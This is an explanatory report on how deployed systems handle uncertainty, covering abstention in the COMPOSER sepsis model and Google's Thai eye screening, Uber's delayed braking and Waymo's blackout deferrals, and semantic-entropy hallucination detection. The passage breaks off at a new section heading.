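Conformal prediction tests whether a new case is unusual compared with a set of stored cases. Suppose a clinic has the heart rates of 100 earlier patients, which average 80 beats a minute, and measures how unusual a patient is by the distance from that average. A new patient with a heart rate of 110 is 30 beats from the average. If 12 of the 100 stored patients are at least that far from it, the new patient's p-value is 12/100, or 0.12. Another patient has a heart rate of 150, and only two stored patients are at least as far from the average, so the p-value is 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.05, the clinic would accept the first patient as familiar and reject the second as unfamiliar.

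The method works with any measure of oddness, and the data don't have to follow a bell curve. If new patients come from the same population as the stored ones, their place in the ranking is random, so the test wrongly rejects only about 5% of them. It isn't guaranteed to reject unfamiliar patients. Someone with a rare disease and a normal heart rate would pass this test.

Researchers usually run the test once for each possible label. A sepsis model would compare a patient with stored septic patients, then with stored non-septic ones, and keep every label whose p-value is above 0.05. It may keep one label, both or neither. COMPOSER abstains when it keeps neither.

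### How COMPOSER screens a patient

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the model. Every hour, it goes through four steps:

1. It takes the latest values of 40 variables, such as temperature, white blood cell count and age, and moves older measurements towards the average. At the initial setting, a day-old reading counts for 54% as much as a fresh one, and training then adjusts this rate for each variable.
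2. A small network condenses the result into a list of 40 numbers.
3. The model compares this list with stored lists from septic patients and from non-septic patients. A patient is odd if their list points in a different direction from most of the stored ones. This gives one p-value for each set.
4. If either p-value is above 0.05, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate".

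The first step also limits how much the model depends on how often staff take measurements. Frequent tests are a sign that a clinician is already worried, and Epic's model had relied on similar signs.

The developers chose the stored examples by trying various limits on missing data and prediction error, then keeping the examples that gave the best results on a measure that weights catching sepsis above avoiding false alarms. A non-septic patient whom the model had wrongly scored as high-risk could be left out, making an indeterminate result more likely for similar new patients. "Indeterminate" therefore partly means that a patient differs from those on whom the model did well. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the stored examples are no longer a random sample of past patients, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply. COMPOSER rejected at least 13.6% of non-septic hours in every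 group of patients, including a random sample from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar's team trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In emergency departments, it declined to make a prediction for 13.6% to 16.1% of non-septic hours and 6.5% to 9.9% of septic ones. In intensive care, it abstained more often on both, but the rate for septic hours was again about half the rate for non-septic hours. In the median group, it abstained on every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients.

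At Emory, the team compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs.

| Department | Model | Non-septic hours wrongly flagged | False alarms per patient-hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Plain network | 17.9% | 0.172 | 13.0% |
| Emergency | COMPOSER | 5.3% | 0.038 | 13.4% |
| Intensive care | Plain network | 33.0% | 0.296 | 23.0% |
| Intensive care | COMPOSER | 9.3% | 0.043 | 24.3% |

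In a 20-bed emergency unit, a drop from 0.172 to 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour would cut false alarms from between three and four an hour to about three every four hours. That is a 78% reduction, but precision barely changed, so each COMPOSER alarm was hardly more likely to be correct. If the false-alarm rates and precision came from the same count, correct alarms must also have fallen by about 77%.

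The plain network's false-alarm rate and precision in intensive care can't come from the same count. At 0.296 false alarms per hour, 1.88 million patient-hours would produce about 558,000 false alarms. A precision of 23.0% would then require about 167,000 correct alarms, but only about 57,000 hours in this group counted as septic.

The likely cause is a rule in the evaluation that silenced a model for six hours after each alarm. That rule limits a model to about one alarm every six hours, or 0.17 an hour, so the plain network's 0.296 must have been calculated without it. COMPOSER's rates are lower than its hourly errors would imply, so they were probably calculated with the rule applied. The precision figures make most sense if the rule applied to both models. If each model then raised about one correct alarm per septic emergency patient, equal precision would mean roughly equal numbers of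 false alarms.

COMPOSER wrongly flagged about 70% fewer non-septic hours than the plain network. But many of the plain network's extra flags may have been repeats for the same patients, which silencing would have removed anyway, so a nurse might have noticed a much smaller improvement than 78%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because the plain network lacked COMPOSER's adjustment for old measurements.

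The team also compared COMPOSER with Epic's model at UC San Diego. In intensive care, COMPOSER's false-alarm rate was again 78% lower. In the emergency department, where the hospital later deployed it, the false-alarm rates were almost the same (0.047 for COMPOSER and 0.050 for Epic's model), and Epic's model had the higher reported precision, 35.9% against 20.8%. COMPOSER's main advantage there was that its median alarm came 2.1 hours before the antibiotic order, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

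Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these results by cause, so that a patient with many missing values might get more lab tests.

### Alerts in two emergency departments

UC San Diego first ran COMPOSER silently while physicians reviewed its output and the team adjusted the model. On December 7, 2022, the university turned on the alerts in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the first 145 days.

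The system produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts with "Will Notify MD Immediately" and closed only 5.9% without responding. These shares stayed steady throughout the period, so there was no sign of alert fatigue.

Abstention may have had little to do with the low number of live alerts. At its false-alarm rate in the 2021 tests, COMPOSER would have produced more than 1,000 false alarms a month in San Diego's emergency departments, several times the total number of live alerts. The rules for delivering alerts probably account for much of the difference. An alert appeared only when a nurse opened the patient's chart. After a response, it did not return for 8 or 12 hours, and it never appeared if staff had already started the standard sepsis treatment.

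In-hospital mortality among septic patients was 9.5%, against an expected 11.4%, a difference the team translates into 22 additional survivors. The expected figure is a projection from a statistical model of how monthly mortality had varied with the season, the number of patients, their severity of illness and other factors. Its 95% interval ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed rate was just below it. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible, since much of the period fell in winter.

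A rough calculation also makes it hard to attribute all 22 survivors to individual alerts. The departments had 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 in 145 days. Boussina and colleagues cite a precision of 20.1% from the earlier tests, which would mean about 225 correct alerts. At the expected mortality rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, so the alerts would have had to save nearly all of them. The patients with alerts may have been sicker than average, or the alerts may have been more precise than in the tests. The team suggests that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

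The study had no control group, since both departments started using the alerts. Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, but not at the other one, which takes complex referrals. The team did not measure harm, such as unnecessary antibiotics, to patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis.

The study also did not test abstention separately. A hospital could do so fairly easily by running the risk predictor silently on indeterminate hours and counting the correct and false alarms it would have raised.

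COMPOSER also has a simple drift detector. A dashboard checks whether the median of each input stays within limits set from the training data, and every two weeks the team checks the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches) and precision. A fall below preset limits would trigger retraining, which had not been needed by the 2024 report.

### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

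*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to COMPOSER that looks for more information when a score is uncertain. COMPOSER's scores run from 0 to 1. A score above 0.75 still triggers an alert directly, but one between 0.5 and 0.75 goes to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that runs in the hospital's own cloud.

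The language model Mixtral searches the patient's notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a positive blood culture. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and others that resemble it, such as pancreatitis and heart failure. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has found a suspected bacterial infection. Mixtral runs only about ten times a day, so it needs little computing power.

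The successor keeps the conformal test, which checks whether a patient resembles the stored examples. A patient can closely resemble them and still score near the threshold because the measurements don't clearly indicate sepsis. More data of the same kind may not help, but the notes might.

The team tried the system on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. Its sensitivity was 70.8%, the same as with COMPOSER alone, but precision rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. Part of the increase may come from the scoring rules. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis ranked among the top five conditions, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked second to fifth for a non-septic patient, the alert seems to have counted as neither, although nurses would have received it.

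The new system ran silently, so no nurse saw its alerts. The trial can't show whether staff would have responded to them or whether patients would have benefited.

The paper also shows no sign of serious drift in the original COMPOSER over about half a year. Its sensitivity was 72.9% in late 2023 and 70.8% in mid-2024, and its precision rose from 22.6% to 25.1%. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2021, because both groups include only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once.

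### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes each year but had only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google equipped 11 clinics with software that could grade a photograph of the retina in less than ten minutes.

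Before that, nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches and got the results one to two weeks later. They sometimes sent worrying images by instant message and heard back within days or hours.

The software was trained on high-quality scans, and to protect its accuracy Google designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. Google's account and the magazine's describe no conformal test or other academic OOD detector. The case is therefore evidence about how abstention affects a clinic, not about any particular method of deciding when to abstain.

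In use, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Lighting matters because the national programme photographs eyes without using drops to widen the pupils, as *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* explains. In a bright room the pupil shrinks, so less light from the retina reaches the camera and the picture may have dark areas.

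Rejection rates like this are common for such photographs, even without AI. *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* states that up to 30% of images taken through undilated pupils may be unreadable. *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs* cites earlier studies elsewhere that found 70% to 95% of images acceptable. Even a perfect threshold would have rejected many images, though Google's may have been too strict.

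### What a rejected photograph led to

Under the original rules, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which for some meant losing a day's work or finding transport. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and resented referrals they thought unnecessary. Slow connections also delayed image uploads. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and that staff could screen only ten in the first two hours.

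The nurses had some reason to think many of these referrals were unnecessary. In Scotland, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and the rest again had ungradable images, according to *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. A US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives followed up 799 patients with ungradable images. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

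These patients were still at some risk, though, and a nurse can be wrong to trust a poor image. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening* found that, of 105 images a retina specialist had called ungradable, first-level graders in Kenya considered 46 readable and saw no retinopathy in 34 of those. Removing the threshold would have spared some patients unnecessary journeys but falsely reassured others.

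Google kept the threshold for rejecting images but changed what happened after a rejection. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and referred only patients who seemed to need it.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported accuracy results for 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The software caught 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many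 the quality threshold caused.

Commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) list several possible benefits of the software that they call "implied but unproven", including more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They also point out that better screening helps only if patients can then get specialist care.

The programme has continued, and Google has announced a partnership with Perceptra to offer the screening to a million underserved people in Thailand. Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that more than 600,000 patients have been screened worldwide. These totals indicate that the software is widely used, but they do not show how many photographs it still rejects.

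### Skipped scores and extra journeys

COMPOSER and Google's software abstained on broadly similar shares of their inputs, but the consequences differed greatly. An indeterminate result in San Diego triggers no alert, and the patient gets the same care as they would without the model. An hour later the model scores the patient again, perhaps with a new blood test. In the 2021 data, San Diego's emergency patients had about eight hourly scores each, so one missing score usually mattered little. A patient in Thailand had a single appointment, and if retaking the photograph didn't help, the original rules required them to travel elsewhere.

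Silent abstention carries a different risk, because staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine when the model has made no prediction. They also have little reason to complain about abstentions they don't notice. If a fault in a laboratory's data feed made half of all results indeterminate, the nurses would only see fewer alerts. In 2021, Shashikumar's team proposed tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results and updating the model when that rate changes. Tracking the rate would also help catch such faults. In Thailand, the rejections were easy to notice, and the complaints led Google to change its procedure.

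An abstention rate that is tolerable in a few clinics can overwhelm a national programme. If Thailand met its target, it would screen about 2.7 million people a year. If the software rejected the images of a fifth of them and each needed an appointment, there would be 540,000 extra appointments a year, or about 11 per working day for each of the country's 200 retinal specialists. Other eye doctors could take many of these patients, and reviewing a photograph remotely is much quicker than examining someone in person, but it still requires an available specialist.

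## Self-driving cars: Uber's delayed braking and Waymo's requests for help

When a hospital model abstains, staff usually have at least a few minutes to decide what to do, but a moving car has only seconds. If its software is uncertain about what lies ahead, the car can keep going until the situation is clearer, or it can stop and wait for a person to decide. An Uber test car kept going in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and killed a pedestrian. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and waited during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, and some blocked streets and emergency crews.

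The published accounts of these events don't mention an ensemble, a conformal test or any other academic method for measuring uncertainty. They are evidence of how companies handle uncertainty once their software has detected it, but not of how well published methods detect it. Uber's car also wasn't fully a production system. It drove on public roads, but it was still in development and had an employee behind the wheel whose job was to take over in an emergency.

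### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, produced the later classifications.

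| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
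| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made each wrong label more harmful. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It couldn't measure her speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to measure her speed, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact, although she had been crossing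 towards its lane the whole time.

Uber hadn't programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered and trained for such pedestrians. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, much like disagreement between the members of an ensemble, but the software didn't use them that way. A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing might have saved the woman's life, though it might also have slowed the car for many harmless objects. Uber could have estimated how many from its recordings of earlier trips.

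### One second of suppressed braking

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression.

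Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, because real emergencies are rare and the software checks for them constantly. If it checked ten times a second and wrongly found an emergency in 1 of every 100,000 checks, the car would make an unnecessary emergency stop about once every three hours. Sudden stops are also dangerous. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether any of these followed a false alarm.

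Waiting a second removes false alarms caused by brief sensor errors, but at 43 mph the car travels about 19 metres in that time.

After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If it couldn't, the car only sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

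A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the limits and this last rule mattered more than the delay. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. The software had already calculated that it couldn't avoid the crash within its limits, so without the delay it would have gone straight to the alert and the gentle slowdown. If Uber had removed the delay and the rule but kept the limits, the car would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit Uber later adopted on how fast braking could increase, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph. These figures ignore any lag in the brakes.

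The delay was also meant to give the operator time to act, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began. The first came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The board's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It called the operator's inattention a typical effect of automation complacency. This is almost the reverse of alert fatigue, in that people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

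The NTSB accepted that a short delay such as action suppression may be reasonable from a technical perspective, because a system in development will produce false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, and had also removed other safeguards. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

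The two companies said that Volvo's system was switched off because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. False alarms were not the reason. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

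Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It treats crossing away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian may do.
- It brakes in an emergency even if it can only reduce the force of the crash.
- It can increase its braking four times as fast as before.
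- It no longer suppresses braking. Uber shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect, before removing it.

Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which shows that the two systems hadn't been incompatible in principle.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because by the time of the report Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake hard.

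In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Better recognition and prediction can therefore ease the tradeoff between false alarms and late braking, whereas changing the length of the braking delay only reduces one while increasing the other.

### Waymo's confirmation checks

Waymo's production cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Their software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe and appropriate to proceed, and stays where it is until they answer. Passing an uncertain case to a person in this way is called deferral.

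Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the blackout, says that the company introduced the checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked during smaller outages. Waymo hasn't explained what triggers a request. It could be a low confidence score, a fixed rule about certain intersections, or both.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

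On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. The most detailed account of what happened to the robotaxis is Waymo's (2026) filing answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

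Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

The filing counts 1,593 stops by 829 cars, an average of about two each, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some resulted from heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine situations such as a crowded merge. The company also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Waymo hasn't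 published the number of requests, so the share of crossings that needed a person's approval is unknown.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

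The city and the company also disagree about when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told of problems with the fleet starting "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. She may have been counting from the main loss of power rather than from the first failed signals at noon. A minute-by-minute record of requests would probably settle the question.

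### How the backlog grows

A small excess of requests over capacity soon produces long waits. Suppose 70 remote workers each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so that together they clear 140 a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait

$$\frac{600}{140} \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes}$$

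Less than five minutes into the surge, new requests wait longer than the regulator's two-minute mark. If requests fall to 100 a minute after the first ten minutes, staff reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

The staff number comes from KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. The other numbers are invented. The real backlog was probably smaller, because 600 waiting requests would have meant that most of the area's 829 cars were stopped at once.

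Average workload is a poor predictor of such a surge. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, each car might have a 0.2% chance of sending a request in any minute. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van on one street and a fallen branch on another, staff get 20 requests a minute on average and rarely more than 40. Ten people could handle the average, so 70 would seem more than enough.

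A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at the same time. If it makes each car ten times as likely to do so, requests rise from 20 a minute to 200. One such hour a month raises the monthly average only to 20.25 a minute, so a manager who planned from averages would hardly notice the surge.

This can be called correlated deferral. Distribution shift tends to cause it because a shift usually changes the inputs of many cars at once. The deferral rate on a shuffled test set is an average, so it doesn't show how many cases will need a person at the same moment. The clinics that used abstaining models faced a milder version of the problem, because a patient waiting for a specialist doesn't block the next patient.

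In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

Smith also questions the stop itself. Engineers expect a fully driverless car to reach a reasonably safe state without human help, for example by pulling over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. A car that stops in an intersection has no harmless fallback like the usual care that patients still got when the sepsis model in San Diego abstained.

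A large blackout was foreseeable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, who said, "This is not an edge case", and gave as the reason that California often loses power.

### An alert for the next surge

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert detects drift by tracking how often the cars defer, much as the COMPOSER team proposed tracking indeterminate results. It needs no labels, and false alarms should be easy to avoid. In the example above, requests jump from 20 a minute to 200, while ordinary variation is only about 4 or 5 either way, so almost any sensible threshold would distinguish the jump from ordinary variation.

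In December the alert might have saved some of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service. But Waymo had already started sending some cars back to the depot at about 3 PM because its own facilities had lost power. Detecting trouble was probably easier than deciding early enough that the outage justified withdrawing the fleet.

Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, its product director said the company can add remote staff when it expects more requests. That works for a predictably busy evening, but a surge can create long waits within minutes, before extra staff are likely to be ready. Company representatives wouldn't tell the supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, or when capacity would increase.

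A California law required operators of driverless cars to have, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses dispatchers' calls, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a reply to its own request for help.

### Fewer checks

The company's other main fix reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now tell its cars when a region has a blackout. The product director said that in a region-wide outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo says its cars now drive "more decisively", which could mean that their confidence is better justified or that they accept more risk.

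The case for better-justified confidence rests on base rates. On an ordinary day, perhaps 20 of every 100,000 traffic lights a car meets have lost power, while glare or another fault causes the software to miss a working light at another 5. When the software detects no light, the signal is really dark 80% of the time, and a check seems sensible. If half the signals in an area have failed, the car will meet 50,000 dark signals for every two or three working ones that its software misses, so a signal that appears dark really is dark more than 99.99% of the time. A car with information about the outage can skip the check without being less careful, at least about whether the light is out.

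The car still has to judge whether it is safe to go, which may be harder in a blackout because other drivers may not take turns. Waymo says police had to direct traffic by hand at intersections. A remote worker might notice an officer the software had missed or misunderstood, and a car that skips the check loses that protection.

Published figures can't be used to determine how much protection the checks provided. Cars drove on after 96% of long stops, but this doesn't prove the checks were unnecessary, because many of those cars had presumably just received an answer from staff. A better measure would be how often staff told a car not to proceed when its software would have gone ahead. If that almost never happened, the checks added little, but Waymo hasn't released the number.

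Waymo told KQED that the 7,000 crossings took place without incident, but this record is also inconclusive. Even with no incidents, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,300 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Remote workers also approved an unknown share of the crossings.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over two problems, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and they entered closed freeway lanes. No source connects the hand-signal recall with the blackout update, and the fault may predate the update. But the recall shows that the software could get police hand signals wrong, an error a remote worker might catch at a dark intersection.

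The cars were also not cautious enough on freeways. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its cars from the state's freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then suspended freeway trips nationwide while it worked on the problem. Such a ban is a crude form of abstention. It stops every freeway trip, including the many the cars could have handled, but it adds no work for remote staff.

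Waymo also tried withdrawing cars in advance. It tracked a storm approaching the Bay Area and reduced its fleet before the storm arrived on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service at about 11 AM. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic, though reducing the fleet left fewer cars at risk. Such preparation is possible for storms because they are forecast, unlike substation fires.

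## Language models: repeated sampling and activation probes

A Waymo car that cannot determine whether it is safe to proceed can stop and request help, but a language model that lacks the information to answer a question often gives a fluent, false answer. Researchers call this a hallucination and have built many detectors for it. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, requires the model to answer each question about ten more times. An activation probe needs no extra answers because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Google has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. No published account seems to name a product that relies on semantic entropy.

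### How semantic entropy works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

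Answers can also differ only in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so a method that compares words would overstate the uncertainty. Semantic entropy compares meanings, in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second language model groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. A formula measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If group i contains a share p of the answers, the entropy is

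$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30. A system could show a warning or decline to answer when the entropy is above a threshold. This "discrete" version of the method performed about as well as the standard version, which also weights each answer by its token probabilities.

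The grouping step can cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

More seriously, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the training data contain a popular misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. An ensemble whose members agree on a wrong answer fails in the same way. Farquhar acknowledged this limit of semantic entropy when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, and said the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

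### Original results and cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using long-outdated models such as Llama 2. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the wording and 0.687 for a simple activation probe.

An AUROC of 0.79 would still mean many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of wrong answers would also flag 38% of right ones. If 1 answer in 10 were wrong, only about 19% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

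The method also needs a lot of computation. Farquhar's team sampled ten answers in addition to the one they graded, so the model wrote eleven instead of one. The second model then had to compare each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing group. That takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The model can write the answers in parallel, but a user would still have to wait for the checks or read the answer before any warning appeared.

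Checking longer texts takes even more work. For biographies, the team split each one into factual claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The 21 biographies contained about seven claims each, so even one question per claim would require about 21 extra answers per biography.

Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. That may well be true for a medical question, but for most products, whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much better semantic entropy is than a detector that needs only one answer.

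### Later tests of hallucination detectors

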